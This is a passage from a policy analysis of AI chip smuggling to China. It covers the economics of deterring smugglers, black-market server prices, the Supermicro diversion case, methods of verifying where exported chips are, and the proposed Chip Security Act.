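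*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) cites two orders of this size, one worth $103 million and the other $120 million. It estimates that several cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million.

The calculation assumes that the authorities arrive after the sale and that the company keeps its profit. If they seize the servers on the way, the company also loses the $100 million it spent, so a smaller risk is enough to deter it:

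| Resale price | Break-even chance of a fine after the sale | Break-even chance of seizure before the sale, plus the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times cost | 25% | 14% |
| 2 times cost | 50% | 25% |
| 3 times cost | 100% | 40% |

When servers resell for three times their cost, the fine alone cannot make smuggling unprofitable, even if the authorities catch everyone. Seizing two shipments in five would remove the profit, and so would a fine that rose with the resale price. If the law set the fine at twice the resale price, smugglers would break even at a 17 percent chance of being caught when servers resell for 1.5 times their cost, and at a 33 percent chance when they resell for three times. The break-even chance would stay below 50 percent however high the resale price rose.

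Prison can also increase F. Becker converted a prison sentence into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value they put on their lost freedom. By this measure, a year in prison is a larger penalty for a well-paid executive than for a courier. People who dislike taking risks will give up smuggling at a lower chance of detection than the table shows, and people who enjoy taking risks will give up only at a higher one.

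Becker also asked how many offences a society should permit. Police and courts cost money, so at some point preventing one more offence costs more than the harm it would do. This is a reason to tolerate some smuggling even if every smuggled chip does harm. It does not justify tolerating enough smuggling to defeat the controls, unless stopping it would cost more than the harm it would do.

### Repeated deals

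A smuggler who faces a 10 percent chance of punishment on each deal has about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting away with ten deals, if the risks are independent. The chance of being punished at least once is therefore about 65 percent over ten deals and 88 percent over twenty.

The higher chance of being fined over many deals does not necessarily deter a company. In the example with a resale price of 1.5 times cost, each deal brings in $50 million and carries an expected fine of $20 million. A company that finds one such deal attractive should find ten even more attractive, although it will probably be fined at least once.

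Each further deal carries a larger expected penalty if one discovery exposes the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a research organisation's estimate of chip smuggling, notes that catching a repeat offender reveals past transactions. Suppose that a company caught on its third deal must pay a total of $600 million for all three. A 10 percent chance of that fine costs $60 million on average, more than the $50 million the third deal would bring in, so the company should stop after two. If the chips resold for three times their cost and each deal brought in $200 million, the expected fine would not match the gain until the tenth deal.

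This kind of deterrence depends on good records, because investigators have to connect a smuggler's deals. Smugglers can try to prevent this by using a new company for each deal. According to CNAS, most of the Chinese chip sellers whom journalists interviewed used shell companies abroad and worked with several distributors.

### Certainty and severity

In Becker's formula, halving the chance of punishment and doubling the penalty leaves the expected penalty unchanged. Becker pointed out that this would save money, since investigations are expensive and higher fines cost the public almost nothing. If offenders did not care about risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and impose ruinous fines on those caught. A 1 percent chance of punishment would deter the company in the first example if the fine were $5 billion, but very few smugglers could pay that much.

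Research on real offenders gives another reason to doubt this policy. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more effectively than the severity of what follows. He discusses five studies of imprisonment that he considers convincing:

- In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail gave people a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines.
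- California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 percent lower than that of a comparable group with one.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
- In Florida, offending hardly fell when young people turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts.
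- In a national survey, young men who reached the age of adult responsibility thought that jail for car theft had become 5 percentage points more likely, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

Nagin infers that a short but nearly certain sentence can deter a lot of crime, while lengthening an already long one deters little. The number of police matters more than the length of sentences. When researchers roughly doubled patrols at high-crime places in Minneapolis, calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. Durlauf and Nagin likewise find strong evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime, and little evidence that its severity does. The psychologist Tom Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment between certainty and severity, and cautions that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect how much they break the rules.

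It is less clear why certainty should matter more than severity. Becker showed that it would if offenders enjoyed risk, at least over the usual range of punishments. Nagin's explanation seems to fit business crime better. People who are arrested can lose their job, their friends and their standing before any court has sentenced them, so much of the punishment depends on getting caught rather than on the length of the sentence. A server distributor may similarly lose its bank and its supplier as soon as investigators name it.

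Nearly all this evidence comes from street crime. Chip smugglers, by contrast, plan for months, keep accounts and can hire lawyers to estimate their risk, so they may pay more attention to the size of a fine than a car thief does. Visible patrols are also less relevant to them, because investigators find chip smuggling by examining orders and customs records. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud, which resembles chip smuggling in this respect, was less affected.

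Severity still matters when profits are high. Nagin stresses that getting caught must have consequences that offenders want to avoid, and a $10 million fine would not stop a deal that earns $50 million, even if the smuggler were certain to pay it. The evidence gives governments good reason to spend on detection before they lengthen sentences, but no good reason to leave fines below the profits from smuggling.

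Detection is also only the first step towards punishment. Suppose investigators discover 40 percent of deals, prosecutors bring charges in half of those cases, and half of the charges end in a penalty that the defendant pays. The chance of paying a penalty is then 10 percent, below the 25 percent break-even point even though the chance of detection is above it. Epoch AI's central estimate that about a quarter of diverted computing power has been discovered therefore doesn't mean that smugglers face a 25 percent chance of punishment.

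### Evading less and evading better

Fear of punishment may change how people offend without making them stop. In 1975, the sociologist Jack Gibbs distinguished absolute deterrence from restrictive deterrence, and Guan and Lo (2021) quote his definitions in *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*. Absolute deterrence means never committing a type of crime, at least partly because of a perceived risk of punishment. Restrictive deterrence means curtailing a criminal activity for a time to reduce that risk, and it applies only to people who have committed the crime at least once.

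The criminologist Bruce Jacobs later divided restrictive deterrence into two kinds: probabilistic, in which people offend less often, and particularistic, in which they learn to avoid detection, for example by hiding a drug sale in a handshake. Guan and Lo reviewed 34 studies of drug offenders and found many such techniques. Some dealers held ordinary jobs as cover or chose safer times and places. Others prepared for a possible arrest by sticking to less serious offences or passing the risk to someone else.

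Sellers have labelled chip shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS. Large orders attract attention. One $120 million order was so big that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation, according to a news report that Epoch AI quotes. Splitting the order would avoid such a visit.

The two kinds of restrictive deterrence differ greatly in how much they help the chip controls. If the risk of punishment leads a smuggler to cut deliveries from 2,000 chips a year to 500, it has deterred part of the evasion, and three-quarters fewer of his chips reach China. A smuggler who instead splits the same 2,000 chips into ten smaller shipments has only become harder to catch. Smaller shipments may still cost more and take longer, which can reduce the total somewhat.

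The authorities may find fewer cases after either change. In *Advancing restrictive deterrence*, Moeller, Copes and Hochstetler (2016) add that offenders may also respond by changing the duration and seriousness of their offending. They also found that offenders grow bolder when they believe their precautions work, which they treat as partly offsetting the reduction in crime. A smuggler who gets through a crackdown by switching routes may therefore become more confident.

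### What black-market prices reveal

Smugglers should want to be paid for the risks they take. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman made this argument about drugs in 1986. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) explains it by comparing dealers with miners and deep-sea divers, who earn more than people doing similar work in safer places. Dealers raise the price users pay to cover the cost of seized goods and to compensate themselves for the risk of prison. Higher prices should reduce consumption.

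For chips, the best-documented price is for a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. It sold in China for about 4 million yuan late in 2025 and about 7 million ($1 million) in April 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. By June it cost more than 8 million yuan. In early December, resellers told the South China Morning Post that the price had held at around 22 million yuan ($3 million) for several weeks, up from about 15 million a few months earlier, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). The resellers' figures are quotes, so actual sale prices may be lower.

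The markup over American prices is less certain because reports differ on the American price. The South China Morning Post compared the $3 million Chinese price with American listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, making it 2.5 to 4 times as high. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, citing the Washington Post, gives a lower American price of $500,000 to $600,000 and a markup of five to six times. The Chinese price in yuan has risen more than fivefold in a year.

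Smuggling has not necessarily become five times as risky, because the markup sets only an upper limit on the risk that smugglers perceive. Those still trading must think that the markup at least covers their expected penalty. A small markup therefore implies a low limit. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, converts the earlier price of 4 million yuan to $589,000, while the server cost about $500,000 in the United States. With that markup of 18 percent and a fine of twice the cost, smuggling is profitable only if the chance of paying the fine is below 9 percent. Smugglers in late 2025 must have thought the chance was below that, unless they bought servers well below the usual price. At three times the American price, the limit rises to 100 percent, so the markup does not rule out any level of perceived risk.

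Personal risk can explain only a small part of such a markup. Caulkins and Reuter note that street dealers spread their risk over far fewer grams than big smugglers do, which helps explain why most of the drug trade's earnings go to the street level. If a chip broker wants $10 million for risking prison, that adds 10 percent to the price of a $100 million shipment, but the markup on B300 servers is now at least 150 percent.

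Most of the price increase since 2025 probably reflects scarcity. Reuters's sources in April blamed strong demand and the March prosecution of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server builder Supermicro. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* also mentions a Chinese customs freeze on legally approved chips. The November rule then restricted foreign rentals, which gave companies that had relied on them more reason to buy smuggled servers. Freedom Bunker calculates that $3 million would rent an equivalent server in the United States for about six years, and few buyers would spend that much on a smuggled server if they could rent there freely.

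American enforcement can make chips scarcer by closing a smuggling route, even if it deters no one. Criminologists call this effect incapacitation. The Supermicro case accounts for about half of the computing power in the publicly alleged diversions that Epoch AI lists. If that route closed, prices would rise even if every other smuggler carried on as before.

Prices are therefore more informative when the quantities are also known. If the price rises while fewer chips arrive, something has restricted supply, but if it rises while more arrive, demand has grown faster than the smuggling. One reseller in Shenzhen said that B300 servers had long been out of stock and that customers had to use older chips, including the five-year-old A100. This suggests that buyers cannot get all the chips they want, but it is not evidence that fewer are getting through than a year ago.

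Drug markets suggest that a falling price does not necessarily mean weaker enforcement. According to Caulkins and Reuter, an American cocaine seller was probably more than five times as likely to go to prison in 2005 as in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much. Pollack and Reuter (2014) conclude in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* that prohibition makes drugs much more expensive, but they find little evidence that tougher enforcement raises prices further. They warn that the few existing studies all have serious problems.

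Tougher enforcement may raise the price of smuggled chips more than it raises the price of drugs. When one country destroys its coca, farmers elsewhere plant more, but smugglers cannot find another manufacturer of Nvidia chips. They have to get them from the legal trade, which a few companies control.

High prices also reward the smugglers who remain. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* reports that a Chinese distributor told the Financial Times that, given such profits, people like him would "always find a way". By the numbers in the table, smuggling would remain profitable if servers sold for three times their cost and the only threat were a fine of twice the purchase price, but not if the authorities also seized half of the shipments.

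### Who has something to lose

Smuggling involves several people and companies, and an expected penalty that deters one may not deter another. Server builders and large exporters should be the easiest to deter. They sell at ordinary prices, so they don't collect the black-market markup. A builder with a 10 percent margin makes $10 million on a $100 million sale, and a 5 percent chance of a $200 million fine is enough to cancel that profit on average. The builder also has offices and bank accounts within reach of American courts, and it needs Nvidia to keep supplying it.

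A company's employees may weigh the risk of detection differently from the company itself. American prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through another company. A salesperson who earns a bonus on such orders can profit while the employer bears the fine. The fine gives the employer a reason to supervise its staff, but the threat of prison affects the staff directly.

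A freight company that carries smuggled AI servers earns the same shipping fee however much they sell for in Shenzhen, so a modest penalty should outweigh its gain. But the company may not know it is carrying servers, since the shipping papers may list them as toys. Penalties can make freight companies check more shipments if the law holds them responsible for failing to check.

The threat of losing its chip supply is serious for a foreign cloud company with real customers, even if no American court can reach it, because it has invested in buildings it cannot move and will need new chips in a few years. Such companies seem to respond to risk. Freedom Bunker cites a Goldman Sachs specialist who saw an unusual number of used B300 systems come up for sale after the November rule, apparently because operators in Southeast Asia wanted to reduce their exposure, though those systems could end up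 with smugglers. The threat is weaker against a cloud company that exists mainly to divert chips, since it has little to lose once it has delivered them.

Brokers collect the markup and need few assets, so they are hard to deter with fines. They can close one company and open another in a different country. Arrest is a stronger threat, but only where local police are willing to help. Singapore has arrested three people it suspects of diverting servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS.

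The final buyers in China have the least to fear. Epoch AI notes that selling the banned chips is not illegal there, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, citing the Financial Times, adds that anyone may trade them after paying the proper taxes. Even so, Reuters' sources said that many Chinese technology companies avoid putting Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of American sanctions. This looks like restrictive deterrence, because a company can keep using the chips if somebody else owns them. Buyers without foreign business have less reason to take even that precaution. The Washington Post found purchase orders for banned chips in the procurement records of Chinese public institutions.

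The United States can still make smuggling harder for these buyers by deterring their suppliers. Even if buying is safe, they cannot get smuggled chips if nobody outside China will risk supplying them.

### Where the model breaks down

The expected-penalty model requires smugglers to have only a rough idea of their chances of being caught, since Becker did not assume perfect knowledge. Smugglers act on their guess even when it is badly wrong. CNAS notes that smuggling American technology to China has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties, so experienced smugglers may have reason to think the risk is low.

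Frequent changes to the rules make the risk of detection harder to estimate. Until May 2026, some exporters could not tell whether a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore was illegal. Such uncertainty probably deters cautious companies from lawful sales and has little effect on smugglers who already know they are breaking the law.

A fine also has to be collectable to deter evasion. If a broker's company has $5 million in the bank and has already passed its profits to somebody else, a $200 million fine costs it only $5 million. Even if the fine were certain, it would not deter smuggling that earns $50 million. Seizing goods in transit avoids this problem because the smugglers have already paid for them. Prison also avoids it, for people the police can arrest.

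State support would also weaken deterrence, because a government that wants the chips for strategic reasons can pay far more than their commercial value, protect smugglers from extradition and compensate them for their losses. The purchases by public institutions show that some state money goes into this market, but not that Beijing directs the smuggling. Beijing has been urging Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and holding up legal imports of Nvidia's. Even with state support, a buyer would need people abroad to order and ship the servers. A payment from Beijing might make prison worth risking for some of them, but it could not replace a server that customs officers had seized in Malaysia.

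## What monitoring can detect

Authorities can punish a smuggler only after somebody notices that chips are missing or have reached the wrong buyer. An inspector may want to know where a chip is, who controls it and what they use it for. Location is the easiest of these to check, because a chip can be in only one place, and use is the hardest, because a chip looks the same whether it is running a shopping site or a weapons simulation.

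*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten methods that BIS, exporters or private auditors could put into practice within about a year. The table gives the paper's effectiveness ratings for eight of these, with the two kinds of video inspection in one row. The paper rates the other two, audits of exporters' customer checks and audits of cloud providers, as medium.

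| Method | What the checker sees | When | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Licences, invoices, shipping and delivery records | During and after shipment | Low |
| Customer checks | The buyer's owners, directors and addresses | Before the sale | Medium |
| Business cross-checks | Whether the declared use fits the buyer's business | Before the sale | Low |
| On-site inspections | The chips and their serial numbers | After delivery | High |
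| Video inspections | Live pictures of the chips | After delivery | Medium |
| Random return requests | A chip that the owner has to send in | After delivery | High |
| Signal-delay checks | How quickly a running chip replies | Once the chip is online | High |

A high rating means that state-backed buyers, companies hiding behind shell companies, and brokers that exist to divert chips would find the method difficult to evade. Medium means a sophisticated evader could get around it, and low means a moderately resourced evader could do so alone. Avellar and Grunewald assigned the ratings by their own judgement, without testing any of the methods, and weighed most costs just as informally. The ratings are therefore an informed ranking, and a high rating does not imply any particular detection rate.

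### Papers and customers

In a document check, the checker traces a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the data centre. The checker compares the export licence with the purchase order and invoice, then compares those with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving log. If an exporter shipped 500 servers to Kuala Lumpur and the warehouse recorded 300, the check reveals a gap of 200 servers that needs an explanation.

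Document checks work only if the documents are accurate and the checker can get them. Evaders can forge documents, and resold chips are hard to trace. A few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, supply many small resellers around the world, and American officials usually need a foreign government's help to see a foreign reseller's records. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that document checks are mainly useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to forbidden customers.

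The law also limits what sellers must find out. A foreign reseller that breaks the export rules is liable, but Nvidia or a server builder is not responsible for the resale unless it knew the reseller meant to divert the chips. A seller still cannot protect itself by staying ignorant. It must inquire if an order has warning signs, and it may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods.

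Customer checks are called "know your customer" checks in banking and export law. Most exporters already collect a buyer's name, address, date of incorporation and financial statements. Avellar and Grunewald propose that in high-risk cases exporters should also identify the buyer's ultimate owners and main shareholders, and use specialised software to check those names against American blacklists. Exporters can do this before shipping the chips, so a successful check prevents the diversion. But the software will clear a front company if its database lacks the real owner, and no check before the sale can show what a buyer will do afterwards.

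An exporter can also compare the declared use with the customer's ordinary business. A small biology laboratory that orders thousands of AI chips ought to attract questions. The method rates low because an evader can set up a front company in a business that would plausibly need the chips.

Exporters have a weak incentive to check their customers carefully, since any problem they find may lose them a sale. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that independent auditors review these checks, and that BIS compare the auditors' reports with its own shipment records to find large customers whom an exporter failed to report.

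### Inspecting the chips

In an on-site inspection, officials or auditors visit a data centre and check the serial numbers on a random sample of chips against the records. Few methods give better evidence, but inspections need trained people and the owner's cooperation. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and for cases where another method has detected a possible violation.

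An inspector also has to know which chips should be in the building. BIS has records of what exporters shipped to a customer, but most customers do not have to report what they still hold. Only certain foreign data centres with a special BIS authorisation must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Even without a list, an inspector can notice that a building is much too small for the number of servers its owner bought.

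Video inspections cost less than visits. A company can install fixed cameras that inspectors watch from elsewhere, or its staff can carry a camera through the building while an auditor tells them where to go. The IAEA keeps cameras in tamper-indicating containers at nuclear sites, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch test stands for missile engines. Video is also less reliable, because the company might stage the scene or replace the live picture with an AI-generated one. Auditors can make such deception harder by giving unpredictable instructions and requiring cryptographically authenticated cameras.

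With random return requests, BIS could check chips without sending inspectors to them. It would choose serial numbers at random and ask each owner to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would leave little time to bring a chip back from another country. BIS does not use this method now. To do so, it would need a central register of chips and their owners, secure storage at each office, and staff who could recognise a substitute chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

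### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to look at every chip to find out whether many are missing. If a fraction f of an owner's chips is missing, the chance that a randomly chosen chip is present is 1 − f. The chance that n randomly chosen chips are all present is (1 − f)ⁿ. An inspector who wants at least a 95 percent chance of finding a gap therefore needs

(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

If 10 percent of the chips are missing, 29 random checks give an inspector about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, because the chance of finding none is 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. The inspector needs about 300 checks for the same chance if 1 percent are missing, and about 3,000 if one chip in a thousand is missing. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 29 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 1,000.

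A fixed number of missing chips gets harder to detect by sampling as the total stock grows. Suppose a government decides that 300 stolen chips are too many. In a stock of 30,000, that is 1 percent, and detecting the loss takes about 300 checks. In a stock of 300,000, it is 0.1 percent, and detection takes about 3,000 checks. A smuggler who takes a few chips from each of many large data centres is therefore harder to catch by sampling than one who empties a single building.

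The calculation assumes that an inspector who checks for a missing chip always notices that it is gone. If the inspector mistakes a substitute for the real chip half the time, finding a 10 percent gap takes 59 checks instead of 29. If the inspector makes that mistake every time, no number of checks will find the gap.

Some chips also go missing for legitimate reasons, such as faults. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, one or two chips in a random sample of 300 would probably have failed and been removed within the past year. Unless owners report these replacements, an inspector checking whether 1 percent of chips are missing will keep mistaking replaced chips for diverted ones.

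Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would add only a small fraction to this routine replacement work. Whether that is true at a single company depends on how few missing chips BIS wants to be able to detect. A data centre with 30,000 chips replaces about 135 a year, so 29 return requests would add about a fifth to that number, but 300 would more than triple the number of chips its staff have to remove. BIS could spread 300 requests over a country with 300,000 chips without burdening anyone much. Those requests would probably reveal a shortfall if 3,000 chips were missing, but probably not if only 300 were.

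### Timing a signal

A chip that is online can help prove its location. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known place, sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, so the server can verify that the right chip replied, provided nobody else has the key.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal spent at most 1 millisecond travelling in each direction:

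distance ≤ 200 km/ms × 2 ms ÷ 2 = 200 km.

If a chip replies to a signal within two milliseconds, it cannot be more than 300 kilometres away, even if the inspector allows for connections faster than fibre, because no signal can exceed the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The chip is probably much nearer, because cables do not run in straight lines and the chip needs time to prepare its reply.

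Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a signal through fibre needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 20 milliseconds is therefore not in Shenzhen. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network or an indirect cable route can delay the answer from a nearby chip. Landmark servers also have to be close together near a border. Parts of southern China are within 200 kilometres of Hanoi, so a 2-millisecond reply to a server there would not show that a chip was in Vietnam.

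Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the chips' firmware (built-in software) would cost less than $1 million to develop and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is the price of 25 of Nvidia's eight-chip B300 servers at $500,000 each. Researchers have built a rudimentary version of the system for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

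The main gap is the time before installation. A server in a crate cannot reply, so this method would not detect a diversion during shipping or storage as it happens. A chip that never comes online may eventually arouse suspicion, but its owner may only be waiting for a building or a power connection. Evaders may also try to interfere with the network or the landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore register each chip to a site and treat an unexpected or missing reply as a reason for a video inspection or a visit.

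A chip's location does not show who is using it. A chip in Malaysia passes a location test even if a company in Shanghai is renting it. Auditors would have to look for such rentals in the cloud provider's allocation logs and bills. These records matter more now that the November 2026 rule covers some of these rentals.

### Who would do the checking

In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 97 percent of them after shipment, according to a summary of its annual report on the legal site Mondaq. These checks cover all kinds of controlled goods, not only chips. Officials can read many serial numbers in one visit, so BIS is limited mainly by how many sites it can reach.

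Export control officers posted to embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the checks, or roughly 1,600. BIS has had only about a dozen such officers in recent years, which would mean well over a hundred checks each. Checks before shipment are especially rare. BIS made 54 in the fiscal year, while it processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025. If a check before shipment goes badly, BIS can refuse the licence, but once the goods are abroad it usually needs a foreign government's help to get them back.

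BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025, and the Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald expect that BIS would be short of resources even with the larger budget, and they say its technology is outdated. They therefore prefer methods that private companies can carry out alongside BIS.

One proposal is for BIS to accredit independent export auditors, who would inspect data centres and review companies' customer checks. No such accreditation system exists yet, but it could let the number of inspections grow faster than the government's staff. Auditors might be lenient with exporters that chose and paid them. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning the auditors itself and repeating a random selection of their inspections.

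### The Supermicro case

The largest American prosecution for chip smuggling shows how some of these methods work in practice. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Supermicro. According to the company's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), co-founder Liaw was a senior vice president and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said the alleged conduct broke its policies and circumvented its controls.

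Prosecutors charged all three with conspiring to violate the export control law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. They say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the conspirators had servers repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent on to China. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that at least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025. The orders passed through Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. The paperwork would therefore have shown an established American manufacturer supplying a foreign customer.

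The customer's size was one warning sign. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the alleged front company accounted for one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that Bloomberg identified the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok. US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space needed for so many servers. All the AI data centres operating in Thailand together used only a few hundred megawatts.

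The officials' figure is plausible. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 and draws 10 kilowatts, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 of them, which together draw 83 megawatts before cooling. A data centre of that size needs a large building and a major power connection, and an exporter can ask to see both.

Nvidia rejected the criticism. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, "not a 'red flag' to be feared". Companies do order servers before their buildings are ready, and Nvidia would lose honest customers if it refused every such order. But a warning sign only obliges a seller to ask questions, and asking where the power for 8,300 servers would come from would have taken very little effort.

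Supermicro's history also gave some reason for caution. It pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through the United Arab Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that its accounting firm, Ernst & Young, resigned in 2024 over concerns about internal controls. Neither event showed that anyone was smuggling chips. The resignation suggests that a private auditor will sometimes drop a client, and that the client may carry on regardless, since prosecutors say the largest known burst of shipments came the following year.

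In December 2025, prosecutors say, Sun lied to a Commerce Department officer inspecting the servers and helped pass off thousands of nonworking ones as the originals. UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*, a Taiwanese news report, says the real servers had already gone to China. The inspection came about seven months after the April and May shipments, so even if it had revealed the substitution, it would have been too late to stop a buyer from installing the real servers and training a model on them.

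On-site inspections still have some value despite the deception, but it shows that a high rating depends on how inspectors carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the people who meet them and check that the equipment works. An inspector who only compares serial numbers with a list is in effect doing another document check.

It is unclear how investigators first learned of the scheme. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations for the inspection, giving prosecutors evidence of the deception, and the indictment followed three months later. But investigators may already have been suspicious when the officer arrived, so neither inspections nor any other single method can be credited with uncovering the scheme.

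Signal-delay checks might have raised suspicion sooner if the servers had been equipped for them, because thousands of servers bought for Thailand would never have come online there. The buyer could have blamed construction delays at first, but that excuse would have become less convincing as it kept ordering more.

Sun has pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The court plans to sentence him on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026) and Chang remains a fugitive, so the allegations against them are still unproven. Liaw's trial was due to begin in November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro. The lawyer said the company's response might contain documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro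 co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*).

Singapore is also investigating. Its Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that Supermicro had given investigators only limited cooperation, according to Mint. Supermicro replied that it had been responsive to Singapore and had cooperated fully with the American and Taiwanese authorities.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some kind of tracking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking or taking inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached forbidden users, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision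 to reinstate Huang as CEO*.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, which Congress has done every year for half a century. The package also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

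The Chip Security Act has supporters in both parties. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has called on Congress to pass it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants every exported chip tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". They argue that the bill would let the government learn about chips diverted after a lawful sale. The Supermicro case supports this argument, since the servers left the United States in orders for a buyer in Southeast Asia.

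The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The bill would impose compliance costs and reporting duties on chipmakers.

The claim that tracking may be infeasible has since become harder to defend. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could do what the bill would require. Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that its neocloud customers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, must use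 its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track the location of processors for US government audits.

Nvidia's announcement is strong evidence that chipmakers can track a cooperative customer's chips, but not that they can track chips whose owner is trying to hide them. A smuggler has no reason to install the software, so the government would learn of the diversion only if somebody noticed that chips had stopped reporting, or had never started, and investigated. That would still be better than waiting for an inspection. The industry's claim that the system is untested is better supported, because nobody has run one on this scale against determined evaders.

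Much would also depend on how the Commerce Department used its new powers. Newsroom America reports that under the draft the government could verify locations through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. An attestation is only the company's word about where its chips are. If the department accepted attestations from everyone, the law would add little to the declarations that the Supermicro conspirators are accused of falsifying. Regular signals combined with surprise inspections would be much harder for smugglers to evade.

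### Licensed chips in China

All these methods become less useful once a chip is lawfully in China. BIS can check the limit on total H200 sales from shipment records alone, but the licence conditions on resale and remote access apply after delivery, when BIS depends on what the Chinese buyers tell it.

The licence allows the chips to be in China, so locating them there does not show who is using them. A signal-delay check could confirm that an H200 was within 200 kilometres of Beijing, but the licensed buyer and a military laboratory could both be in that area. To find out who was running programs on the chip, inspectors would need the buyer's usage records, which the buyer could edit before sharing them.

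American officials also need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a site in China. The government could delay a visit or limit what the officials see, and Chinese courts would not enforce an American licence condition against a Chinese company. Requests to return randomly chosen chips would have the same weakness. A chip that arrived at the US embassy in Beijing on time would prove that it was in China, but not who had been using it the day before.

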